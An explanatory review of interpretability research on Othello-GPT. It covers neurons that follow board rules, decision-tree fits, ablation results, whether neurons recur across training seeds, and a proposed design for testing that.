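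A single neuron can activate strongly only when all three conditions hold. In a made-up example, each condition adds 2 to the neuron's total and the bias is −5. The total is then 1 when all three conditions hold and at most −1 otherwise. The GELU turns a total of 1 into an activation of 0.84 and the lower totals into values slightly below zero.

The output weights strongly raise the score for C0, as expected if the neuron detects this pattern. They also slightly raise the score for D1, which makes little sense because D1 is already occupied when the neuron fires strongly.

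Nanda also plotted the neuron's activations separately for positions with and without the pattern. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but the neuron stayed off in some positions that had it. Its activation may depend on a further condition that Nanda did not identify.

### A neuron that updates three squares

The neuron L1N421 helps track who owns each disc. Lin and others described it in 2024, and Singh, Wen and colleagues extended their project in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The detailed case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts with a game whose sixth move is A4. After layer 0, the probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly classified C4 as "theirs", and L1N421 was the largest single contributor to the change.

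L1N421's output weights push B4, C4 and D4, the three squares below A4, towards "theirs". Another neuron, L0N260, fires when A4 is the latest move and helps to turn L1N421 on. This makes sense because the player who just moved at A4 is now the opponent, so any discs captured in the column are "theirs".

But a move at A4 may capture along the row or a diagonal instead. The case study checked what happened in 50 games:

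| Squares below A4 after the move | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both theirs | 37 | Fires, correctly |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | Stays off |
| B4 and C4 are occupied, but at least one is mine | 7 | Fires, wrongly |

The neuron therefore marks the column as theirs if A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule of thumb was wrong about at least one square in 7 of the 44 games in which the neuron fired, but later layers corrected all these errors by layer 4.

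A second neuron, L0N377, turns L1N421 off when B4 is empty. If B4 has been played, three attention heads in layer 0 send L0N377 a strong negative signal. Without that signal, L0N377 fires and outweighs the positive input that L1N421 gets from A4. Among the 50 games, L0N377 fired in exactly the five where B4 was empty. L1N421 also stayed off in a sixth game, where C4 was empty, but the researchers did not trace how the model detected this.

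Even in the original example, the path from A4 through L1N421 explained only 20–25% of the change in C4. The neuron contributed about 37% of the change, and about 60% of its activation came from the A4 signal. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30% of the feed-forward layer's direct contribution. Like L1N421, both fire rarely and push squares below A4 towards "theirs", so the three resemble the near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2.

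### Hundreds of neurons for legal moves

Lin and others then searched the whole network for neurons like L5N1393. They treated each neuron as a classifier that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold. For each neuron, they looked for a set of board patterns, each of which makes the same move legal, and checked whether the neuron fired exactly when at least one of those patterns was present. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched their patterns with an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

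Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all legal-move patterns, and neurons with F1 above 0.9 covered 90.6%. Lin and others counted 1,036 patterns, but only 960 can occur. The other 76 start on the four central squares, which are never empty. The neurons may therefore cover a slightly larger share of the possible patterns.

Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. In layer 7, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of a legal move. Lin and others suggest this helps even out the predictions, since every legal move is equally likely in random play.

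Some neurons respond to the stage of the game, whatever moves the players have made. Lin and others call these clock neurons, and L0N18 is one example. The stage helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early on but often are later. The clock neurons seem to use the signal that encodes each move's position in the sequence. How the rest of the network uses them is unclear.

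Lin and others concluded that the model probably computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small area and are sometimes wrong. The probe's reading of a square often swings back and forth across layers 0 to 4, as expected if many imperfect rules were adding their contributions. The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

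A bag of heuristics might also explain the model's mistakes, if some situations are too rare for the heuristics to handle. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This rise is compatible with the explanation but does not test it.

### Does each square need its own copy of a rule?

L1N421 applies its rule only to the squares below A4. Having a separate rule for each place can look like a failure to learn the game, since a programmer would write one rule for capturing discs and apply it everywhere. One reader who commented on the study questioned whether a transformer of this size could do much better.

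An image network can apply one detector at every place in a picture. A transformer reuses its weights at every place in the sequence, which in Othello means after every move, not at every square. The same vector represents all 64 squares, and a neuron's input weights are fixed, so a neuron that checks C0, D1 and E2 cannot also check the same diagonal one column to the right. Even if the network used a general rule, it would need a copy for each place on the board, so the rule might not save anything.

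The commenter also explained why the model cannot simply update a finished board after each move. At earlier moves, a layer can only use what the layers before it computed. If the board is complete only after layer 5, layers 0 to 5 cannot use the previous move's completed board to compute the next one. They have to use partial results, which may be likely but not certain to be right.

Othello-GPT's representations of adjacent squares tend to be similar. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the probe directions from a set of square vectors. About 60% of these vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares on the board, a higher share than in their comparison models. They did not study whether the model's neurons use this similarity.

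### Fitting a decision tree to every neuron

Singh and colleagues automated the search for neurons that follow rules. They described each position with 320 yes-or-no facts: 192 for whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, 64 for the latest move, and 64 for which discs it flipped. Using 6,000 games, they trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from these facts.

A decision tree sorts positions into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question. These trees had a depth of 4, so they used at most four questions per position and produced at most 16 groups. For each position, the tree predicts the average activation in that position's group. The tree's score, $R^2$, is the share of the variance in the activation that its predictions explain. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar score for their yes-or-no tests.

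In layer 5, the score was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The cutoff is a convention, and a neuron can pass it even if its tree leaves almost 30% of the variance unexplained.

The researchers compared the trees with two simpler methods. One was lasso regression, which predicts the activation from a weighted sum of a few facts. It did worse than the trees, as expected if neurons detect combinations of facts. For example, suppose a neuron fires only when three independent facts are all true, and each is true half the time. The best weighted sum has an $R^2$ of only 0.43, while a tree with three questions predicts the neuron perfectly.

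RIPPER, an established algorithm for learning logical rules, only predicts whether a neuron is on or off, so the researchers compared it with trees trained to do the same. They counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a tenth of its maximum. The trees again did better.

The trees also matched the neurons' weights best, although they were trained only on activations. For each neuron, Singh and colleagues listed the facts whose probe directions aligned unusually closely with the neuron's input weights. The trees selected more of these facts than the other methods did.

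The researchers also replaced the activations of all neurons scoring above 0.7, in several layers at once, with their trees' predictions. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they replaced the same activations with zeros or averages, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the model's move predictions.

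### Removing the neurons for one pattern

If a neuron detects one line, removing the neuron should make a move less likely when that line makes the move legal, but not when a different line does. Singh and colleagues tested this on all 60 playable squares. For each square, they chose two lines of three squares that would make a move there legal. One was diagonal and the other ran along a row or column, and both were equally far from the centre. They randomly chose one as the target and used the other as the control.

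They then used the trees to find neurons that should fire for the target line and set those neurons' activations to zero. They compared positions that had the target line but not the control line with positions that had the control line but not the target. The table shows how often the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value.

| Probability falls below | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
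|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of original | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| 5% of original | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| 1% of original | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

On the strictest measure, the effect was about ten times as common for the target outside the central 4 × 4 area. This is good causal evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. The effect was less specific for the 12 playable squares next to the centre, possibly because neurons there serve several patterns.

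### Why the effect is incomplete

Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than 92% of the target cases. Falling below that level is a strict criterion, because the move's logit would have to drop by about 4.6 if the others stayed the same. The average drop was 1.85, which leaves roughly a sixth of the original probability.

The model still ranked the legal moves correctly in 99.8% of cases. In one example, removing the neurons lowered the logit for D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, still above the illegal moves' logits of about 2.19.

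Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms, which they haven't found, predict the same move. Several explanations are possible. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fall short of the cutoff, and some of those may still help detect the target line. A tree with four questions can't fully describe a capture of three discs, which depends on five squares. A third line might also make the move legal in some positions, since the researchers excluded only the control line. And because Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, other neurons may compensate for the missing ones.

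A second representation of the board could also serve as a backup. To look for one, Singh and colleagues removed the probe directions from the stream and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes scored 33%, the same as guessing at random among three answers. The researchers take this as confirmation that there is no second linear representation. However, always answering "empty" would be right for about half the squares over an ordinary game, so a well-trained probe should score well above 33% even with no information about the board. The result is hard to interpret unless the test weighted all three answers equally.

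Superposition may also explain why many neurons don't fit a simple rule. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, says it limited Singh and colleagues' results. Zhang trained a six-layer model on a 6 × 6 board and replaced each feed-forward layer with a sparse dictionary of features. Decision trees predicted feature activity with an F1 above 0.99 for 58.1% of the features tested in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last.

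If superposition were the only obstacle, separating the features should have made the later layers easier to describe too. Singh and colleagues also found the opposite trend for neurons, which fit rules best in layers 5 and 6. The results are not directly comparable, because Zhang used a different model, deeper trees and about 700 facts about the game. Zhang attributes many of the unexplained features to properties missing from that list.

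### How discs change owner

The evidence for single-neuron rules is weaker for captures than for legal moves. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) found that attention is important for tracking who owns each disc. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* had already identified heads that attend only to one player's moves. Maar proposed that these heads copy each disc's owner from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. Because "mine" and "theirs" swap every turn, some heads have to reverse the label as they copy it.

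To test this, Maar kept only the average activation and the parts of the stream that represent ownership and recent flips. Maar passed these through the attention layers and compared the probes' readings with those from the layers' normal output. The readings agreed on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Copying therefore accounts for much of attention's effect on the board representation, although Maar calls it a rough approximation.

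The feed-forward layers still have to flip the discs that the latest move captured. Maar found a neuron, L1N1411, that seems to do this for one diagonal. Its weights suggest it fires after a move at H7, G6 or F5 captures the discs between that square and an opposing disc on C2. In one game, it marked D3 as flipped and changed that square's owner.

Maar then tested whether such neurons explain captures in general. Each rule specified a direction, the number of discs captured and the square where the line ended. Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, Maar replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and checked whether the model still flipped the right discs. In most layers, this worked no better than replacing the activations of every neuron. It worked better only in later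 layers, where many neurons remained active.

Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and acknowledges that the code may contain a bug. L1N421 is sometimes wrong and other neurons correct it, so a small group of rule-following neurons could fail when tested without the rest, even if each one contributes to the right answer. The result counts against the idea that a few reliable neurons handle each capture, but it does not rule out that the model uses a bag of heuristics.

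Singh and colleagues describe Maar's findings as global "flip" circuits that are not based on rules. This description goes beyond Maar's evidence, which supports copying by attention but does not establish how the model computes new captures.

Easily described information about captures can also be spread across several neurons. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a smaller Othello model and broke the output of each layer into dictionary features. One feature in the first feed-forward layer is active when the latest move is at C1 and flips the disc to its right. Such a feature can combine the outputs of several neurons, so examining neurons one at a time could miss it.

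Maar also found that the last feed-forward layer could predict legal moves using only the residual stream from the end of layer 0 and the output of the last attention layer. The model's top choice was then illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. Much of what the middle layers compute can therefore reach the output through the last attention layer, so a neuron's output weights alone may not show its full effect on the predicted moves.

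### Comparison with neurons in language models

Several kinds of neuron in Othello-GPT resemble the families that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2.

| Neuron in Othello-GPT | Closest family in language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| L0N260, which fires when A4 is the latest move | Single-token neurons | Each move is always one token with one meaning |
| Clock neurons | Position neurons | The stage of the game helps to predict which moves are legal |
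| L5N1393 and other pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 | Prediction neurons | They usually raise one move, and the rules show when they should fire |
| Pattern neurons in layer 7 | Suppression neurons | They lower the probability of a legal move |
| L1N421, which updates the board | No clear equivalent | Its effect is on the model's record of the game |

These neurons also appear in a similar order in both kinds of model. Neurons that raise particular predictions are common in the later layers, and neurons that lower them appear at the end. However, these similarities in function do not show that any particular neuron recurs.

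Nanda, Lin and others, Singh and colleagues, and Maar each examined one trained network. So did Zhang and He and colleagues, who trained their own. None of these studies compared neurons across seeds. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron in a model for a 6 × 6 board that fires when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine. This is the same kind of neuron as L5N1393 but detects a different line on a different board.

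Neurons in two networks could be perfectly interpretable and still not match. Suppose three lines can make a certain move legal, each occurs in 5% of positions, and no two occur together. One network might have a neuron that fires for only one of these lines, and another network a neuron that fires for all three. A short rule describes each neuron exactly, but the correlation between them is only about 0.55. With a rotated baseline of 0.2, their excess correlation would be 0.35, which is too low for either to count as universal based on this match.

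## Do universal neurons appear in networks trained on games?

Whether universal neurons appear in networks trained on games is an open question. A search in early December 2026 found no study that matched individual neurons between Othello or chess transformers trained from different seeds, though one may exist, especially for chess, where the search was brief. *What is Universality in LLMs?* (Shuyang, 2025) discusses how to find universal neurons in language models. Several studies compare Othello networks in other ways, and their results help show what a direct test would need.

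### Stability features in two Othello models

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, came closest to a seed comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of two Othello-GPT models with different seeds and looked for features that indicate stable discs, which no later move can flip. They counted corner discs, which are always stable, as well as edge discs next to a stable disc and interior discs with eight stable neighbours. They labelled 104,000 boards from 2,000 games this way.

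They scored each feature on each square by its AUROC, which is the chance that the feature is more active on a random board where the square holds a stable disc than on a random board where it doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. About 70% of the scores above 0.8 in one model, and 55% in the other, came from the second to fourth of the eight layers.

The two models therefore seem to represent stability at similar depths, but Du and colleagues did not match any features between them. They acknowledge that the results varied between seeds and that the "stability" features may combine simpler ones, such as whether a corner is occupied.

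The stage of the game is another possible explanation. If a corner were equally likely to be taken at any point in the game, a feature that only rose with the move number would have an AUROC of about 0.83 for that corner, which is above the threshold. In one model, two features in the same layer passed the threshold on 24 and 26 squares, with scores of at most 0.86, so they may mainly follow the stage of the game. The highest scores, about 0.95, were for two corners, and the move number alone would not explain them.

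The same study checked its disc-colour features across ten SAE seeds, which shows how consistent the SAEs are but doesn't show how similar two Othello models are.

### Retrained models of different sizes

In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang trained their own eight-layer model on the games that Li and colleagues released. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" can be compared with those that Nanda and colleagues trained on the original Othello-GPT.

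| Probe accuracy | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Retrained model | 90.8% | 97.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The two models reach almost the same accuracy at every depth, so this way of representing the board is not specific to one training run. Linear probes for black and white also did poorly in both models.

Chiu and colleagues then trained five models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, produced legal moves 94.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best model. Probes on the first layer were about equally accurate in models with one, four and eight layers, so the first layer seems to extract a similar amount of information about the board regardless of how many layers follow it.

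Some types of attention head also recurred. The shallow models had "my-turn" and "your-turn" heads, which attend to one player's moves. But sorting heads into types is a much looser comparison than matching neurons, because two heads of the same type can differ in everything else they do.

The researchers also found that a model can play reasonably well without any apparent use of its board representation. In deeper models, the board was easiest to read from the last layers, but editing it seemed to have the most effect around the middle layers. Equal probe accuracy in two models therefore does not show that they use their board representations in the same way.

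### Aligning different architectures

Yuan and Søgaard compared models that differ much more. They aligned seven pairs of Othello models, drawn from six of their seven kinds. For each pair, they ran both models on the same games, fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to the other's, and measured the average cosine similarity on test games.

They fitted the map in two ways. The supervised method used 1,000 games, with vectors from the same position labelled as pairs. The unsupervised method used no pairs. It first trained the map so that another network could not classify vectors by the model they came from, then refined the map with Procrustes alignment. The table gives the similarities as percentages.

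| Pair | Championship, supervised | Championship, unsupervised | Random games, supervised | Random games, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 81.4 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 80.1 |
| Bart and T5 | 69.2 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3 | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| Bart and Mistral | 88.0 | 96.1 | 79.1 | 97.2 |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 80.1 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 72.6 |
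| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn very similar board features, but the scores are hard to interpret because the study has no baseline from untrained models. Suppose that, within each of two models, all the vectors share a component that accounts for 80% of their squared length. A rotation that aligns the two models' shared components would then give an average cosine of about 0.8, even if everything else were unrelated.

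The models were also poor players. The comparison used versions trained on only 20,000 games, and 27–38% of their top-ranked moves on random games were illegal. Models with error rates this high may not share an accurate representation of the board, and the alignment may instead reflect something easier to learn, such as the move number. A plot of one game shows the models' vectors following similar paths over its 60 steps, which would also happen if the vectors mainly recorded the move number.

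It is also odd that the unsupervised map scored higher in 5 of the 14 comparisons. If the score measured how closely the map brings each position to its true counterpart, knowing the correct pairs should normally help.

Even a sound alignment of final layers would reveal little about neurons. The final layer is one step from the output, so two models that predict the same moves are likely to have similar vectors there, whether or not their earlier layers are similar. When Yuan and Søgaard compared every layer of GPT-2 and Flan-T5, the similarity was highest near the end.

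### Two games inside one network

*MetaOthello* has the baseline that the previous study lacks. In one experiment, the researchers trained a single network on both ordinary Othello, called Classic, and a version called Iago. Iago has the same rules but scrambles the tokens, so the token for one square in Classic stands for a different square in Iago. The researchers then trained separate board probes for the two games and compared the probes' directions.

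The average cosine similarity was 0.03, about what unrelated directions would give. Rotating the probes to fit each other raised it to 0.98. Doing the same with randomly shuffled probes gave 0.68, so the real probes match much better than chance.

The baseline is high because a rotation is flexible. In 512 dimensions, a rotation has $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ adjustable numbers, more than the $192 \times 512 = 98{,}304$ numbers in the 192 probe directions being aligned. An aligned similarity of 0.7 would therefore mean almost nothing here, although it might look impressive without the baseline.

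In a second test, the researchers fitted one rotation to the activations from all layers. They then gave the network Classic games that hadn't been used for the fit and rotated its residual stream partway through the network. They scored the predictions against the corresponding Iago moves, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every move the same probability. The score was −2.9 without the rotation and nearly perfect with it at every layer but the last. The network therefore processes both games in almost the same way, but in rotated coordinates.

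But a single network learned both games in the same training run. Training can reward a network for reusing one mechanism for two games, while nothing rewards separate networks for developing the same mechanism. The result is evidence that one network can share a board representation between games, not that separate networks converge on the same representation.

The released models include one trained only on Classic and another trained only on Iago. For a closer test, researchers could give both models the same games, each in its own tokens, and match their neurons. They could also test the mixed network. Its two sets of board directions are nearly at right angles, so a neuron that reads only the Classic directions responds very little to the Iago ones. The network may have two neurons for the same line of discs, one for each game, or a single neuron that reads both sets of directions. Researchers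 could find out by matching its neurons' activations on Classic games with those on the same games in Iago tokens.

### Networks trained on chess

The evidence from chess also concerns representations. Zhang cites work by Toshniwal and colleagues showing that transformers trained on lists of chess moves learn to track the board, and *MetaOthello* cites a similar result by Karvonen (2024). *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found strong evidence of concepts that people would recognise in a network that learned chess only by playing against itself.

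This suggests that the game itself leads networks towards some of the same concepts that human players use, but it doesn't show that two chess networks represent those concepts with matching neurons.

### How different neurons can produce the same board

Two networks can have exactly the same board representation, with no rotation between them, and still have no matching neurons. Suppose a disc on one square can change owner in 16 ways, one for each combination of four capture directions and four possible numbers of captured discs. Each way occurs in 1% of positions, and no two occur together.

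Network A has four neurons for updating the disc's owner, one for each direction. Network B also has four, one for each number of discs. All eight add the same vector to the residual stream when they fire. Whenever the disc changes owner, exactly one of these neurons fires in each network, so both networks make the same update and a probe would decode the same board from both.

But each neuron in A shares only one of its four cases with any neuron in B. The correlation between them is

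$$\frac{0.01 - 0.04^2}{0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 0.22,$$

which is far too low for either to count as universal. In the terms that Gurnee and colleagues use, these networks agree in representation but not in implementation.

Neurons that fire on nearly the same positions may also have different functions. Singh and colleagues ranked the neurons in Othello-GPT by how well their decision trees detect that the latest move flipped the disc on G2. Of the top four, two push the model's record of G2 towards "theirs", while the other two have different effects related to that square. A seed test should therefore compare output weights as well as activations.

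### Mirror-image neurons

Othello also has symmetries that can hide a match between neurons. Let $(r, c)$ be the row and column of a square, each numbered from 0 to 7. The game starts with two discs of one colour on (3, 3) and (4, 4) and two of the other colour on (3, 4) and (4, 3). Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the capture rule, because straight lines stay straight. But Black always moves first, so the transformed game is legal only if the black discs still start on the same two squares.

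Three transformations meet this condition:

- a half turn, $(r, c) \to (7-r,\ 7-c)$
- a reflection in the diagonal from top left to bottom right, $(r, c) \to (c, r)$
- a reflection in the other diagonal, $(r, c) \to (7-c,\ 7-r)$.

Quarter turns and left–right or top–bottom reflections swap the starting colours. For example, (2, 3) and (2, 4) are left–right reflections of each other, but Black can open at only one of them.

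At every turn, a game transformed in one of the three allowed ways has as many legal moves as the original. With random play, the two games are therefore equally likely to appear in the training data.

Othello-GPT has an input embedding vector and a set of output weights for each square. Suppose we permute these among the squares of a trained network according to one of the transformations, $g$, and leave every other weight unchanged. The new network processes the transformed game exactly as the old one processed the original, so both have the same average loss. If the random starting weights have the same distribution for every square, training is just as likely to produce either network.

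Because each transformation undoes itself, the activation of neuron $j$ in the new network on game $s$ is

$$a'_j(s) = a_j(g(s)).$$

The feed-forward weights in the two networks are identical, yet the neurons now respond to mirror images of their original patterns. For example, Nanda's neuron L5N1393 detects a line that makes C0 a legal move. Its counterpart in another network could detect any of four lines:

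| Transformation | Empty | Theirs | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C0 | D1 | E2 |
| Half turn | F7 | E6 | D5 |
| Diagonal from top left to bottom right | A2 | B3 | C4 |
| Other diagonal | H5 | G4 | F3 |

The 960 patterns that can make a move legal form 256 such families. Of these, 224 have four members, and the other 32, which lie along the two long diagonals, have two.

This matters only when a network treats members of a family differently. If each network has a separate neuron for each of the four members, an ordinary test can find a counterpart for every one. But if each network has a neuron for only one member of every four-member family, chosen at random, the test would find matching neurons for only about a quarter of these families, even though every neuron in one network has an exact mirror image in the other.

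To control for symmetry, researchers can run the first network on the original games and the second on each of the four versions, including the unchanged one. They should count ordinary and mirror-image matches separately. They should also give the rotated baseline four attempts, because the best of four matches tends to be better than a single match.

Chess mostly avoids this problem. A left–right reflection swaps the starting squares of the king and queen, so it doesn't turn ordinary games into other legal ones.

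### Neurons that follow the stage of the game

The move number can have the opposite effect and make unrelated neurons look similar. As an Othello game goes on, the board fills up, some lines become more common and edge moves are more often legal. Neurons that detect different things may therefore become active at the same stage.

Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the shares of two neurons' variance that come from differences in their average activation between move numbers. Their correlation is

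$$\rho = \rho_{\text{stage}}\sqrt{R_1R_2} + \rho_{\text{board}}\sqrt{(1-R_1)(1-R_2)},$$

where $\rho_{\text{stage}}$ compares these averages and $\rho_{\text{board}}$ compares what remains after subtracting them. Suppose that two neurons never fire in the first half of a game, then each fires in 40% of positions in the second half, independently of the other. The move number accounts for a quarter of each neuron's variance, so their correlation is 0.25 even though they detect unrelated patterns.

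Researchers can remove this effect by subtracting each neuron's average activation at each move number before computing correlations. This also removes the effect of neurons firing on every other move, a pattern Nanda noticed in Othello-GPT.

The rotated baseline offers some protection, because random mixtures of neurons also tend to follow the stage of the game. But it may not be enough when a few neurons follow the stage much more closely than the rest. However, clock neurons do track the stage, so subtracting the averages would hide a true match between them. A seed test should therefore include results with and without this correction.

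### A practical seed test

A suitable test could follow the design of Gurnee and colleagues, with five models that differ only in random seed. Each would train without dropout on 20 million random games. Before matching neurons, the researchers would check that all five models predict legal moves and that linear probes recover the board state from each model's activations.

Matching the neurons would take little compute. Two Othello models have about 268 million pairs of neurons to compare, less than 3% of the number for two GPT2-medium models. The researchers would need one set of games to choose each neuron's partner and another to measure the correlation. They should divide the data by game, because positions from the same game are similar. Opening moves would still be a poor test of whether the correlation holds on new data, because the first two moves have only 12 possible sequences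 and the same early positions would appear in both sets.

Rare patterns require many games. A line that appears once in 10,000 positions would occur about 590 times in 100,000 games of 59 positions each.

The small vocabulary also makes high correlations more likely by chance. A first-layer neuron that responds only to the latest move has at most 60 different activation values, however many games the researchers use. If moves are equally common, the best of 2,048 random mixtures would have a correlation of about 0.43 with it by chance. The rotated baseline subtracts this chance correlation, so even a perfect match has an excess correlation of only about 0.57. The usual threshold of 0.5 would leave little room for small differences, so the researchers should report the full range of correlations for each layer. They should also repeat the matching on untrained networks, where any matches come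 from the inputs and architecture instead of learning.

The code from Singh and colleagues could then help explain the matches. They found that training their decision trees on more than 6,000 games made little difference. Their tool takes a board pattern and lists the neurons whose rules it satisfies. Researchers could fit trees to every seed and look up each pattern with its mirror images. This would show whether an unmatched neuron has no equivalent in the other network or whether that network combines the same pattern with others.

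Finally, the researchers could remove matched neurons from both networks. If these neurons have the same function, removing them should make the same moves less likely in both networks, and the drop should be larger than after removing other neurons with similar activity and weights from the same layers.

### Few rules, but many ways to divide them

Neurons may recur more often across Othello models than across language models, because Othello's rules are exact and every training run has to learn them. The network also has far more neurons than there are patterns that make a move legal. A single neuron can detect a whole line, so if training favours the simplest detectors, separate networks should arrive at many of the same ones.

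The opposing prediction is that networks divide the same rules among neurons in different ways. Sixteen patterns, spread across five directions, can make C0 a legal move. If each pattern belongs to exactly one neuron, a network can group them in 10,480,142,147 ways. If it keeps the patterns in each direction together, it can still group the five directions in 52 ways. Some groupings are probably easier to learn than others, but predicting legal moves doesn't require any particular one.

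Work on other small tasks shows that this can happen. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* looks for the smallest part of a network's activation space that is necessary and sufficient for a task. Transformers trained on sequences from the same simple random process had cores with the same dynamics but in nearly perpendicular directions. The difference in direction alone doesn't rule out matching neurons, because rotating the residual stream and the neurons' weights together leaves the neurons' activations unchanged.

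The paper's results on modular addition are more relevant. The networks first formed a compact solution, but as training continued with a penalty on large weights, they spread the same computation over many equivalent components. If something similar happens in Othello models, neurons may match less well between models late in training than soon after the models learn the rules. Comparing saved checkpoints would test this.

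A seed test could also distinguish the two predictions. If networks learn the same simple detectors, individual neurons should match and their decision trees should give the same rules. If networks learn the same rules but divide them differently among neurons, individual matches should be weak, but small groups of neurons that affect the same move should predict each other well.

If neither individual neurons nor small groups match across networks, the networks may rely on different rules of thumb. Neurons such as L1N421 sometimes make mistakes that other neurons correct, and another training run may produce neurons that make different mistakes. In that case, probes on the early layers should misread different squares in different networks, even when the networks predict the same legal moves.
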